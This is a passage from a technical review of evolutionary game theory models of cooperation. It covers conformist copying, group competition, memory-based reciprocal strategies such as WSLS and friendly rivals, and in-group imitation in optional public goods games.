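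The table illustrates this for a group of ten with b = 3, c = 1 and β_in = 1. All in-group comparisons use payoffs in the top row, and half do in the other rows. The last column gives the β_out above which selection favours cooperation when there are many such groups.

| The other in-group comparisons | Lone cooperator takes over group | Lone defector takes over group | β_out needed |
|---|---|---|---|
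| None | 0.0000045 | 0.736 | 6.0 |
| Random | 0.0020 | 0.452 | 2.7 |
| Conformist, β_C = 1 | 0.0012 | 0.300 | 2.8 |
| Conformist, β_C = 5 | 0.00013 | 0.093 | 3.3 |

Cooperation does much better in the conformist rows than in the top row because people pay less attention to payoffs, as the random row shows. Conformity itself makes it harder for a newcomer of either kind to take over a group, and in this example strong conformity hurts cooperators more. Compared with random copying, it makes a lone defector about five times less likely to take over and a lone cooperator about 16 times less likely.

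The strength of conformity in the published comparison is uncertain because β_C is 1 in the figure's caption but 5 in the text. In the group of ten, conformity is worse for cooperation than random copying at both values. The difference is small at β_C = 1, where the required β_out hardly changes, and large at β_C = 5, so the discrepancy affects the size of the effect but probably not its direction.

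Conformity does protect cooperation that is already common. Molleman and colleagues show that, within a single group, enough conformist copying can make full cooperation stable, because a defector is still unusual even though it earns more than everyone else. The donation game then has two stable outcomes separated by a threshold, like the game in Boyd and Richerson's model. But a lone cooperator who has just copied an outsider starts far below that threshold.

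### Copying a neighbour or replacing a group

The case for conformity goes back to Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd, who argued in 1998 that it stops rare defectors from spreading in cooperative groups. Groups then become more uniform internally and stay different from each other, which strengthens selection between groups. Other theorists replied that conformity also stops rare cooperators from spreading. Molleman, Quiñones and Weissing (2013), in *Cultural evolution of cooperation*, suspected that the two sides disagreed partly because they had different kinds of group selection in mind.

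They simulated 50 groups of 20 people who played a public goods game with a multiplier of 3 and a contribution of 1. Most simulations began with one group of cooperators and 49 groups of defectors. In a within-group event, a person either compared payoffs with a group member or used another rule: copying a random member, following the majority of three members, or copying the group's leader. In a between-group event, a person either copied someone at random from the population or compared the average benefit from the public good in two groups, with some error. If the other group seemed to do better, one of two things happened:

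- Under contagion, the person copied one random member of that group.
- Under replacement, the person's whole group became a copy of the other group with probability 1/20. This made the expected number of people who changed the same as under contagion.

Payoff comparison favoured defection within groups, since a defector was always 1 unit ahead. But it strongly favoured cooperation between groups, since each member of a cooperating group received 3 units from the public good and members of a defecting group received none. Given the size of the errors, a defector who compared the two groups would judge the cooperating group better more than 99 per cent of the time.

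Under contagion, cooperation spread in a narrower range of conditions with conformity than with random copying. A person who copied a cooperator from another group became the only cooperator in a group with 19 defectors. One cooperator can't be the majority among three different people, so conformists never copy that person, whereas people who copy a random member sometimes do.

Under replacement, conformity widened the range of conditions that favoured cooperation. The whole group switches together, so no lone cooperator has to win over a group of defectors. Lone defectors still arrive in cooperating groups when people copy outsiders at random, and conformity removes them without hindering the spread of cooperation. Conformity helped most when between-group events were rare and less than about 40 per cent of within-group copying was based on payoffs. When between-group events were frequent,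 defectors arrived faster than conformity could remove them.

The benefit also depended on starting with a group of cooperators. Molleman and colleagues ran further simulations that began with only defectors and let people change strategy spontaneously in 1 per cent of events. Conformity then hindered cooperation even under replacement, because cooperators could not take over a first group that others could copy.

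Following a leader helped cooperation under both forms of group selection and both starting conditions. One leader who switches to cooperation can bring along a whole group, even if cooperation is rare there. This agrees with the findings of Lehmann, Feldman and Foster, but the leaders in the simulations were random members who held the position permanently. Molleman and colleagues point out that real leaders have interests of their own, and that a leader who takes payment out of the public good might make cooperation harder.

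Changing the number and size of groups, or letting groups interact only with their neighbours, did not change these conclusions. The simulations are therefore consistent with part of the case for conformity. Conformity preserves existing differences between groups, which helps cooperation when groups replace each other. But when behaviour has to spread from person to person, as in the two-level model, conformity also preserves defection.

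### Why competition between groups often fails

Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, found that competition between groups is usually not a more dependable route to cooperation, even if replacement avoids the difficulty of lone cooperators. They simulated populations of 40 groups with 24 members each. In the game, one player could transfer part of an endowment to another, who could then transfer something back, and every transfer doubled in value. Players could treat members of their own group and outsiders differently. From time to time two groups competed, and the winner replaced the loser with a copy of itself.

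When people met each partner only once, cooperation within groups evolved only if three conditions held together:

- Few enough people migrated. Cooperation could evolve when 8 of the 24 members of each group migrated per generation, but not when 16 did.
- The richer group almost always won. If resources had a weaker influence on the outcome, a cooperative group's extra earnings did it too little good.
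- People migrated before they played. If they migrated afterwards, they took their earnings with them, and the group that had cooperated did not have those resources when it came to compete.

Another problem arose when groups stayed in place, because a winning group then had a copy of itself as its neighbour. If the two competed, one cooperative group could win only at the expense of another. Efferson and colleagues therefore argue that one can infer little about how strongly group selection acted from the number of ancestral wars without also knowing which groups fought each other and who died.

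These results depend on how alike the groups were. In the simulations, only about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in strategies lay between groups. In the two-level model all of it does, because out-group copying is so rare that each group settles on one strategy before anyone copies an outsider again. The two models make different assumptions about how people mix, and real populations probably fall somewhere between them. Efferson and colleagues suggest that forms of cultural learning that keep groups different would make group competition more effective.

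Repeated interaction did not sustain cooperation on its own either. Strategies that started with generous transfers and raised them over time could invade, but random changes then left the population open to strategies that gave more than an uncooperative partner but less than a cooperative one. These gave way to strategies that reduced their transfers over time, and cooperation collapsed. When groups also competed, cooperation often survived, even where neither repeated interaction nor group competition achieved much alone. Groups with stable, generous exchange won often enough to make up for the slow drift away from generosity.

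Efferson and colleagues compared these simulations with an experiment among the Ngenika and Perepka, two horticultural groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea who live about 30 kilometres apart and remember no hostilities between them. Each player received five kina, about half a high daily wage for informal labour. The first player could transfer some of this, and the second player said in advance how much they would return for every possible transfer. First players gave more to members of their own group. Second players tended to return more than they received from members of their own group and less than they received from outsiders.

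Only the simulations that combined repeated interaction with group competition regularly produced this pattern. The match counts against the two simpler explanations as Efferson and colleagues modelled them. It is weaker evidence that the combined process happened in the past, since people could also learn to treat outsiders more warily during their own lives.

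## Reciprocal strategies with in-group and out-group copying

Efferson and colleagues combined repeated meetings with contests between groups. Murase and colleagues combined repeated meetings with copying instead, and most of their 2022 paper is about strategies that respond to a partner's earlier actions. A person who defects against such a partner may lose the partner's cooperation in the next round, so a defector no longer always earns more than the cooperators in its own group. Whether dividing people into small groups then helps cooperation depends on the size of the benefit b.

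### Strategies that remember one round

Two members of a group play the donation game with each other for infinitely many rounds, and each one's payoff is the average per round. The cost c is 1 throughout this section. A memory-1 strategy chooses the next move by looking only at the previous round, which has four possible outcomes: both cooperated, only the player did, only the partner did, or neither did. With a choice between two moves after each outcome, there are 16 such strategies. These matter most here:

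- Always cooperate and always defect ignore the previous round.
- Tit-for-tat repeats the partner's last move.
- Grim cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round.
- Win-stay lose-shift (WSLS) keeps its last move if the partner cooperated and changes it if the partner defected.
- S7, which has only a number for a name, cooperates only after a round in which both players defected.

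Players occasionally make the wrong move by mistake, once in a thousand rounds in most of the simulations. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns defecting until another mistake interrupts them, and in the long run they cooperate only half the time. Two WSLS players recover quickly. In the round after the mistake, the player who defected does so again and the other switches to defection. Both then switch back to cooperation.

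The table shows what the player in each row earns per round against the player in each column when b = 3 and mistakes are very rare.

| | WSLS | S7 | Tit-for-tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSLS | 2 | 0.33 | 1 | −0.5 |
| S7 | 1.67 | 1 | 0.67 | −0.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| Always defect | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

A WSLS player and an S7 player repeat a three-round cycle. Both defect in the first round, both cooperate in the second, and in the third WSLS cooperates while S7 defects. WSLS earns 0, 2 and −1, an average of 1/3 per round, and S7 earns 0, 2 and 3, an average of 5/3.

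### Partners and rivals

Game theorists sort many of these strategies into two classes, one of which is partners. A partner strategy cooperates fully with a copy of itself, and its co-player can earn at most b − 1, the payoff from mutual cooperation. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, add that partners are "nice", meaning that they are never the first to defect, so a co-player does best by cooperating.

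Only three of the 16 memory-1 strategies cooperate fully with themselves despite mistakes: always cooperate, WSLS, and a strategy that defects only after mutual defection. Of these, only WSLS can be a partner, and only if b is at least 2. A defector playing against WSLS receives b every other round, an average of b/2, which exceeds the mutual cooperation payoff of b − 1 when b is below 2.

A rival strategy never earns less than its co-player, whatever the co-player does. Four of the 16 strategies are rivals: always defect, Grim, tit-for-tat, and a strategy that cooperates only after a round in which it alone defected. A rival can still earn little, as when two players who always defect both earn nothing. S7 beats WSLS but is not a rival, because it earns 2 less than a co-player who always defects. None of the 16 is both a partner and a rival.

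### What each kind of copying favours

The general condition from the two-level model also holds for repeated games, with the long-run averages as payoffs. As before, AB is what an A player earns against a B player.

When in-group copying dominates and groups are pairs, selection favors strategy A over B if AB > BA, where AB is A's payoff against B. This condition suits rival strategies. When out-group copying dominates and there are many groups, the condition is AA > BB. WSLS does well here because it earns 2 against itself, compared with 1 for S7 and 0 for always defect.

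When β_in and β_out are equal, the condition becomes

MN·(AB − BA) + (MN − 2)·(AA − BB) > 0

The group size N and the number of groups M appear only as the product MN, the total population. In a large population, selection therefore favours A over B when AA + AB > BA + BB, however the population is divided into groups. Economists call such a strategy risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to use A or B. With b = 3, WSLS scores 2 + 0.33 = 2.33 and S7 scores 1.67 + 1 = 2.67, so selection favours S7. WSLS overtakes S7 only when b exceeds 5, but it overtakes always defect at b = 3.

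The division into groups can matter even when the intensities are equal. Murase and colleagues point out that the condition determines only which of two strategies selection prefers, and that the strength of this preference still depends on M and N. With more than two strategies, M and N affect how common each one becomes.

### Sixty pairs or one group of 120

Murase and colleagues simulated 120 people who could use any of the 16 strategies. Everybody started with the same strategy, a single mutant appeared, and the takeover formula gave its chance of spreading to the whole population. Each run introduced a million mutants in this way. Both intensities were 10, so observers nearly always copied a clearly better earner. The simulations divided the population in different ways, from 60 pairs to a single group.

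| b | Sixty pairs | One group of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Always defect, Grim, tit-for-tat and WSLS all common | Almost only always defect and Grim |
| 3 | Mostly always defect and Grim, then WSLS and tit-for-tat | WSLS almost all the time |
| 6 | Full cooperation | Full cooperation |

Pairs cooperated more than the single group at b = 1.5 and less at b = 3, and the division made no difference at b = 6.

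Another set of simulations increased the number of groups while keeping group size fixed. A single pair hardly ever cooperated, because only outscoring the partner mattered. Adding pairs raised cooperation up to a limit, in line with the factor (M − 1)/M in the general condition. With groups of 32, the number of groups made little difference.

Murase and colleagues contrast these results with a model by van Veelen and others, in which people are more likely to meet others who use the same strategy. Raising that likelihood always seemed to increase cooperation. Dividing people into small groups can also work against cooperation, because a newcomer needs to beat only a few neighbours to take over a group.

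### Why pairs lose cooperation at b = 3

Murase and colleagues traced the difference by repeating the analysis with only five strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, WSLS and S7. They included S7 because selection favors it over WSLS across the widest range of b. These five strategies produced about as much cooperation as all 16.

When one player in a population of 120 WSLS players, grouped in pairs, switches to S7 at b = 3, the S7 player earns 1.67 and its WSLS partner earns 0.33. With β_in = 10, the partner almost certainly copies S7. Both then earn 1, while players in the other 59 pairs earn 2, so out-group copying favours WSLS. However, the in-group difference of 1.33 in S7's favour outweighs the out-group difference of 1.

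In one group of 120, the same S7 mutant mostly meets WSLS players and earns 1.67 from each, while the WSLS players mostly meet one another and earn nearly 2. S7 players earn more than WSLS players only once there are about 39 of them, and S7 is very unlikely to spread that far by chance. The next table gives the probability that one S7 player takes over the entire population, calculated with the formulas of Murase and colleagues and ignoring the small effect of mistakes.

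| b | Sixty pairs | One group of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.997 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.96 | less than 10⁻²⁵ |
| 6 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Selection favours S7 over WSLS at b = 3 in both arrangements, as the condition requires. In the single group, this only means that a lone WSLS player is even less likely to take over a population of S7 players than the reverse. Neither replacement happens in practice, so a population of WSLS players keeps using WSLS.

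WSLS can get started in the single group by a different path, in which tit-for-tat replaces always defect and WSLS then replaces tit-for-tat. Each step has a probability of nearly one in five. Once WSLS is established there, every mutant is at a disadvantage. But in pairs, the first S7 mutant will probably replace WSLS, and always defect will then replace S7, because it earns 1.5 in a mixed pair while S7 loses 0.5.

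WSLS would fare better against S7 if individuals gave more weight to outsiders' payoffs. With sixty pairs and b = 3, selection favours WSLS if β_out is more than about 1.36 times β_in. With many pairs, WSLS beats S7 at any b above 2 if β_out is twice β_in, compared with any b above 5 if the two are equal. The benefit levels at which dividing the population hurts cooperation therefore apply only when the two intensities are equal.

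### How tit-for-tat enters a population of defectors

At b = 1.5, cooperation cannot last in either arrangement, because a player who always defects earns 0.75 against a WSLS player, more than the 0.5 that two WSLS players each earn together. The population cycles as tit-for-tat replaces always defect, WSLS or always cooperate replaces tit-for-tat, and always defect returns. The average level of cooperation depends on how quickly tit-for-tat can end a period of defection.

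When a tit-for-tat player is paired with an always-defect player, both earn about 0, so copying within the pair leaves both playing tit-for-tat about half the time. They then earn 0.25 each while players in all other pairs earn nothing, so outsiders copy tit-for-tat. A single tit-for-tat player therefore has almost a 1/2 chance of spreading the strategy to all sixty pairs.

In a single group of 120, a lone tit-for-tat player also earns about as much as the defectors, but the strategy has to spread by drift for some time before tit-for-tat players meet each other often enough to benefit. Murase and colleagues report a 0.18 chance of it taking over at b = 1.5, but their formula gives about 0.10 for b = 1.5 and 0.18 for b = 3. The corrected value widens the gap between pairs and the single group, which strengthens their explanation.

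Small groups thus make it easier for tit-for-tat to replace defection and for S7 to replace WSLS. At b = 1.5, WSLS is short-lived anyway, so only the first effect matters much. At b = 3, WSLS can last a very long time in a single group, and pairs lose this advantage.

### When mutation is as common as out-group copying

These results assume that one strategy takes over the whole population before the next mutant appears, which can again take extremely long. With b = 3 and both intensities at 10, a defector who has just copied WSLS from another pair converts its defecting partner with a probability of about two in a billion. WSLS pairs and defecting pairs therefore coexist for hundreds of millions of comparisons.

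Murase and colleagues also studied these strategies when mutation is about as common as out-group copying, the case in which mutation reduced cooperation in the one-shot game. Each group still settles on one strategy, but different groups can keep different ones. What matters is the ratio

r = ν / (ν + μ_out)

which is the share of mutations among all mutations and out-group comparisons. With very many groups, the fraction x_A of groups that use strategy A changes at the rate

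(1 − r) · Σ α(A,B) · x_A · x_B + (r/16) · Σ [x_B · ρ(A,B) − x_A · ρ(B,A)]

where both sums run over every other strategy B, and ρ(A,B) is the chance that a lone A player takes over a group of B players. The number α(A,B) is the chance that a B player copies an A player from another group and A then takes over the group, minus the same chance in the opposite direction.

The first sum is the effect of out-group copying. It contains x_A because people can only copy a strategy that some other group already uses. The second sum is the effect of mutation, which can introduce any of the 16 strategies into any group. A mutant strategy only has to take over the group in which it appears, whether or not any successful group already uses it.

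#### A worked case with three strategies

The equation is easy to solve with only three strategies (always defect, tit-for-tat and WSLS, so 3 replaces 16), groups of two, and selection so strong that the better earner in a pair always wins. Tit-for-tat ties with each of the other two strategies, so it has a 1/2 chance of winning when paired with either.

Out-group copying turns defecting pairs into tit-for-tat pairs and tit-for-tat pairs into WSLS pairs. It does not turn defecting pairs directly into WSLS pairs, because a WSLS newcomer loses to its defecting partner. But a mutation to always defect immediately turns a WSLS pair into a defecting one. If r is small, these changes balance when two thirds of the pairs use WSLS, one third always defect, and a fraction of about r use tit-for-tat.

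The shares of WSLS and always defect don't depend on the benefit b, because only the order of the payoffs matters. They don't depend on the ratio r either, because it affects transitions in both directions equally. Mutation breaks up WSLS pairs at a rate proportional to r, and the tit-for-tat pairs that lead back to WSLS also have a frequency of about r.

If r rises to 1, out-group copying stops. WSLS then falls to one ninth of the pairs, tit-for-tat has one third, and always defect has the remaining five ninths.

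#### Results with all 16 strategies

Murase and colleagues compared 100 pairs with one group of 200 people at r = 0.01. They set both intensities to 30/(b − 1), so that the gain from mutual cooperation had the same influence on copying at every b. In the single group, hardly anyone cooperated when the benefit b was small, and nearly everyone did when it was intermediate or large. In the pairs, people cooperated about half the time, almost regardless of b.

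At b = 3, WSLS was the most common strategy in the pairs, followed by S7, Grim, always defect and S13, which cooperates only after a round in which it alone cooperated. These last four are the only strategies that beat WSLS in a mixed pair. Cooperation in the pairs hardly depended on r when r was below about 0.1, and fell as r rose further. Simulations of the whole process agreed closely with the equation.

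The pairs again did better than the single group when b was small and worse when it was large. The ratio of mutation to out-group copying also has a large effect. The appendix to *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* covers 1,000 pairs with mutations much rarer than out-group comparisons. In that case, memory-1 players cooperated almost all the time at b = 6 but less than half the time at b = 3. When mutations and out-group comparisons happen at comparable rates, cooperation is intermediate at both values. Extremely rare mutation gives WSLS time to displace the last defecting pairs when b is large, whereas more frequent mutation keeps creating new ones.

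The order of the assumptions matters here too. Letting r shrink towards zero in the equation may not reproduce the results for extremely rare mutation, because the equation already assumes an unlimited number of groups, and no single strategy has time to take over all of them.

### Strategies that are both partners and rivals

In groups, a strategy has to avoid losing to its neighbours and earn enough with its own kind for outsiders to copy it. No memory-1 strategy does both. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, searched exhaustively through strategies with longer memories and found some that are both partners and rivals, which they call friendly rivals.

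Their main example is CAPRI, named for its rules. A CAPRI player cooperates as long as both players do, accepts punishment after defecting by mistake, punishes a partner's defection, helps recover cooperation after mutual defection, and otherwise defects. Against most other strategies it behaves much like Grim, but two CAPRI players return to full cooperation after a mistake.

The general condition explains why friendly rivals are hard to replace. Suppose a mutant appears in a population where everyone uses the same friendly-rival strategy. The mutant cannot earn more than its friendly-rival partner, and a group of mutants cannot earn more than b − 1 each. Both the in-group and the out-group terms are therefore zero or negative for the mutant. Its chance of taking over is at most 1/(MN), the value under neutral drift, for any group size, number of groups, and b.

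Friendly rivals need a memory of at least two rounds, and even then they are rare. They make up about one in 8,000 of the deterministic memory-2 strategies and one in 2.6 million of the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ memory-3 strategies. To test whether they would evolve anyway, Murase and Baek simulated 1,000 pairs in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*. For each mutation, they first drew a memory length at random, from zero to three rounds for the player's own moves and for the partner's, and then a strategy of that length. Without this step, simple strategies such as always defect would almost never have appeared.

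With memory-1 strategies, WSLS and rivals shared the population and cooperation was intermediate, as before. With memories of up to three rounds, cooperation was close to 100 per cent, even at b = 1.5. A defector who copies a friendly rival from another pair no longer adopts a strategy that loses to the other defector in its own pair. The friendly rival strategy often spreads to both players in the pair, and more players from other pairs then imitate them.

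Longer memory made little difference in a single well-mixed population, where friendly rivals reached a share of only about one in a thousand and cooperation at b = 1.5 remained rare. In such a population it is usually enough to be a rival if the population or the benefit is small, and a cooperative strategy like WSLS if both are large. Longer memory could even reduce cooperation. In a group of eight people at b = 6, memory-1 players cooperated nearly all the time and memory-3 players about 80 per cent of the time, because the memory-3 set contains strategies such as CAPRI that exploit WSLS and still cooperate among themselves.

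#### Why frequent mutation helps here

With 1,000 pairs, friendly rivals were the most common strategies only when r was above about 0.001. With 100 pairs, the threshold was about 0.01, so it seems to be close to 1/M.

Mutation broke up cooperation among the memory-1 players, but here it protects friendly rivals, because their main threat comes from other cooperative strategies. Some of these earn as much as a friendly rival and can replace it by chance, although rivals can then exploit them. Frequent mutation keeps introducing rivals, which displace the exploitable cooperators before they spread but cannot displace friendly rivals. When r was lower, friendly rivals lost their majority to other cooperative strategies. Cooperation stayed high on average, but it was less stable, and a new friendly rival took a long time to appear.

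Zhang and Perc (2016), in *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection*, reached a similar result with a different game and a different form of group selection. In their model, people play public goods games, can make their contributions depend on what others contribute, and belong to groups that sometimes come into conflict. The strategy that eventually dominates again cannot be exploited within a group and contributes fully among its own kind.

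The success of friendly rivals depends more on how mutation works. In the simulations, mutant strategies are drawn at random from a huge set, regardless of what players currently do, so a complicated three-round strategy can appear fully formed among defectors. Remembering more rounds also carries no penalty. If players could cooperate with any probability instead of always or never, exact friendly rivals would have no chance of arising at random, though Murase and Baek suspect that strategies close to them would succeed.

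### Cooperation in one large population

Reciprocity can also persist without group structure when the benefit is small. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated single populations in which each person chose one partner at random for a repeated game and then compared payoffs with a random role model by the Fermi rule. With 1,000 people and one mutation in every hundred updates, memory-1 players cooperated almost fully in the donation game. Populations of 1,000 and 10,000 still cooperated at a high rate with costs up to 99.7 per cent of the benefit. In the simulations of Murase and colleagues, cooperation in a single group already failed at b = 1.5, where the cost is 67 per cent of the benefit.

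Nowak's players could cooperate with any probability after each outcome, and many mutants had probabilities close to 0 or 1. When Nowak allowed only the 16 deterministic strategies, populations of the same size no longer reached full cooperation in the donation game. A larger strategy set was not enough to ensure cooperation, as populations of 100 with rare mutation mostly failed to cooperate when costs were high. Cooperation usually broke down when reciprocators drifted towards excessive leniency. In large populations, frequent mutation slowed this drift by maintaining a mixture of strategies.

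The finding that pairs cooperate more than a single group at a low benefit therefore applies to small populations, rare mutation and the 16 deterministic strategies. Nowak did not divide the population into groups, so these simulations do not show whether pairs would still have an advantage under the conditions that allow one large population to cooperate.

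## Copying only inside the group in a voluntary public goods game

In the models so far, everyone had to play. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) let people opt out and found that cooperators then survive in a single large population, but only as part of an endless cycle. *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation* (2025) reports that this cycle can settle into a steady state if people copy only members of their own group. Copying only inside the group kept cooperation from spreading in the donation game, but in this game it can help cooperators survive.

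### Three strategies that chase each other

The optional public goods game adds a third strategy, the loner, who declines to play and receives a fixed income σ. From time to time, g people drawn at random from a large population are invited to play. Cooperators accept and pay 1 into the pool, while defectors accept and pay nothing. The pool, multiplied by r as before, goes only to those who play. If only one person accepts, there is no game and that person also earns σ.

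The income σ lies between 0 and r − 1, so a loner does better than a player in a group of all defectors but worse than a player in a group of all cooperators. With r = 3 and σ = 1, the loner earns 1, compared with 0 in the group of defectors and 2 in the group of cooperators.

When most people cooperate, defecting gives the highest payoff. When most people defect, staying out does. When most people stay out, the few who take part end up in very small games, where cooperating is worthwhile. A contributor in a game of S people gets back r/S for each unit contributed, which is more than one unit if S is smaller than r.

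Cooperators can earn more than defectors on average, even though a defector earns more than the cooperators in the same game. Hauert and colleagues explain this with two games of ten players and r = 5. In a game with eight cooperators, a cooperator earns 3 and a defector 4. In a game with two cooperators, they earn 0 and 1. Across both games, the average cooperator earns 2.4 and the average defector 1.6, because most cooperators are in the game with higher payoffs. This effect can occur in small random games because their number of cooperators varies a lot.

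Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001), in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*, calculated the average payoffs when x, y and z are the shares of cooperators, defectors and loners:

defector's payoff = σz^(g−1) + r · x/(1 − z) · [1 − (1 − z^g)/(g(1 − z))]

defector's payoff − cooperator's payoff = 1 + (r − 1)z^(g−1) − (r/g)(1 − z^g)/(1 − z)

The second line depends on the share of loners and on nothing else about the population. If r is 2 or less, it is positive for every z, and the population always returns to loners after brief bursts of cooperation. If r is above 2, it is zero at exactly one value of z, and a mixed equilibrium exists in which all three strategies earn σ. The formulas give these equilibria for g = 5 and σ = 1:

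| r | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 23% | 11% | 66% |
| 3 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| 4 | 27% | 53% | 20% |

A more productive pool draws people into the game, but most of the newcomers defect. Among those who play, the cooperators' share is σ/(r − 1), which falls as r rises. Everyone still earns 1 in all three rows.

A population that starts away from the equilibrium does not converge to it. If people copy by Schlag's proportional rule, the population circles the equilibrium and keeps returning to its starting point. Each strategy still earns σ on average over a cycle.

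Hauert and colleagues call these dynamics "highly degenerate" because small changes in the assumptions can destroy cycles that neither grow nor shrink. In their simulations with 5,000 people who always copied a better earner, the population settled into oscillations of constant size. If people instead switch to whatever strategy currently earns the most, without copying anyone, the population spirals into the equilibrium.

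Chance also disturbs the cycles. *Oscillatory dynamics in evolutionary games are suppressed by heterogeneous adaptation rates* (Masuda, 2008) reports simulations of 200 people with g = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1. The swings grew until two of the strategies died out, and in populations of this size the survivor is usually the loner. Cooperation therefore lasts only if something damps the swings.

### Playing together, copying apart

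*Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation* puts each person in one of two groups but draws the players of every game from both. Payoffs therefore depend on the shares of the three strategies in the whole population, and cooperators in both groups earn the same on average. People play many games between comparisons, so the payoffs they compare are close to these averages.

Each person compares payoffs only with members of their own group and copies by Schlag's proportional rule. Write P_C and P_D for the payoffs of cooperators and defectors, and x₁, y₁ and z₁ for the shares in group 1. In large groups, and with a suitable unit of time, the shares change at the rates

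cooperators: x₁ · (P_C − A₁)

defectors: y₁ · (P_D − A₁)

loners: z₁ · (σ − A₁)

where A₁ = x₁P_C + y₁P_D + z₁σ is the average payoff in group 1. Group 2 has the same equations with its own shares and its own average. Only the averages differ between the groups.

Because cooperators earn the same in both groups, and so do defectors, the ratio of cooperators to defectors changes by the same percentage in both. If group 1 starts with three times as many cooperators per defector as group 2, it will always have three times as many, even as the totals change. The same holds for loners per defector, so copying inside the group preserves these differences between groups. Under the Fermi rule this is only approximately true, as long as payoff differences are small compared with 1/β.

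The population has the same mixed equilibrium as before, because the payoffs have not changed. At this equilibrium, with r = 3, 27 per cent cooperate and everybody earns 1. Separate comparison can only determine whether the population settles there, not raise cooperation above this level.

### When the swings die out

The 2025 paper finds that the population may settle at a stable equilibrium, approach a cycle of fixed size (a limit cycle), or go through rock-paper-scissors oscillations. Cooperation becomes stable if the groups do not start out polarised around a single strategy. The game's parameters determine whether a mixed equilibrium exists, which again requires r above 2. Beyond that, the outcome depends on how the groups differ.

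With two groups, the equilibrium is stable against small swings if the group with more loners has the smaller share of cooperators among its players, and unstable if it has the larger share. This holds for every r above 2, whatever g and σ are. The table shows one stable and one unstable case for two groups of equal size at the equilibrium, with g = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1.

| Case | Group | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners | Swings |
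|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 42% | 27% | 31% | Shrink by a quarter per cycle |
| A | 2 | 12% | 27% | 61% | |
| B | 1 | 27% | 12% | 61% | Grow by a third per cycle |
| B | 2 | 27% | 42% | 31% | |

The totals are the same in both cases. If the two groups were identical, the swings would stay the same size, as they do in the single population of Hauert and colleagues.

The damping in case A arises because a rise in loners removes more defectors than cooperators from the game. Suppose the odds of staying out rise by 10 per cent in both groups. Group 1 loses 3 per cent of its players, and group 2, which has more loners, loses nearly 6 per cent. Most of group 2's players are defectors, so the cooperators' share of the remaining players rises from 50 to 50.2 per cent. Playing now has a higher payoff than staying out, and people return to the game. In case B, most players in the group with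 more loners are cooperators, so a rise in loners reduces the cooperators' share. This lowers the payoff from playing, and still more people stay out. In a single population, a rise in loners does not change the cooperators' share among the players, so it has neither effect.

The condition does not cover populations that start far from the equilibrium, where the proviso about polarised groups matters. In the extreme case, one group contains only cooperators and the other only defectors. Nobody then sees a different strategy to copy, so nothing changes, even though defectors earn more than cooperators (1.2 against 0.8 when g = 5 and r = 3). This cooperation is not stable, because defection would start to spread if a single defector appeared among the cooperators.

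### What the stability depends on

Separate comparison alone does not protect cooperators. Without the loner's option, a defector always earns 1 − r/g more than a cooperator, and both groups move to defection at the same speed. The option to stay out creates the mixed equilibrium, but in a single population it only produces the cycle. The damping comes from lasting differences between the groups, which must be of the kind in case A. Separate comparison keeps those differences in place.

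The result also depends on this game's payoffs. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where wins and losses are equal in size, the same group equations give cycles that neither grow nor shrink, however the groups differ. The result may therefore not hold in other games whose strategies beat each other in a cycle.

Changes other than in-group copying can also calm the cycles. Masuda let people copy anyone but made some copy faster than others. When the slowest copied at a fifth of the average speed and the fastest at nearly twice the average, the swings in the population of 200 stayed much smaller, and cooperators survived far longer. Hauert and colleagues placed people on a grid, where they played with and copied their neighbours. Cooperators then persisted whenever r exceeded σ + 1, or 2 in the example. Without loners, cooperators needed an r of about 3.9.

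### A little out-group copying, and chance

In the model, people never copy members of the other group. Even a little such copying would weaken the result if people sometimes copy others who earn no more than they do. At the equilibrium everyone earns σ, so a person following the Fermi rule who compares themselves with an outsider copies them half the time. This leaves the totals unchanged but makes the two groups more alike. If 1 per cent of comparisons are with the other group, the difference between the groups halves after about 70 comparisons per person.

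One cycle in case A takes about 40 comparisons per person when β = 1. The damping weakens as the groups become alike, and by a rough calculation from the equations, the swings shrink by only about 30 per cent in total before the damping disappears. After that, the population keeps cycling with swings of constant size. If out-group comparisons are ten times rarer, the swings nearly vanish before the damping disappears. But the groups still become alike eventually, and nothing then damps a later disturbance.

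Whether groups that copy each other become alike depends on the copying rule. Under proportional imitation nobody copies an equal earner, so groups at equilibrium can stay different even if people look outside their own group. *Imitation dynamics in population games on community networks* (2020) compares proportional imitation with an S-shaped copying rule, similar to the Fermi rule, in linked communities. In a game whose totals settle down under both rules, proportional imitation left the communities different from one another, while the S-shaped rule made them alike. A rock-paper-scissors population kept oscillating under the S-shaped rule. Masuda's equations also imply that two subpopulations that copy each other must be identical at equilibrium if people sometimes copy worse earners.

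The equations also leave out chance, because they describe very large groups. In a small group the last cooperator may switch by chance, and the model has neither mutation nor out-group copying to bring cooperation back. The ratios that keep the groups different would also drift. Damping of a quarter per cycle might control the swings in groups of several thousand. Simulations of finite groups could test whether it would also do so in a population of 200, where chance alone made Masuda's cycles grow until only one strategy was left.

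### Why looking outside helps in one model and not in the other

In Murase and colleagues' model, people play only inside their own group, so an observer who looks outside can see that cooperating groups earn more. In the 2025 model, games mix both groups, so a cooperator earns the same in either group, and an observer learns nothing from outsiders' payoffs that they could not learn from group members' payoffs. Comparing the groups' average earnings would not help either, since both averages equal σ at the equilibrium.

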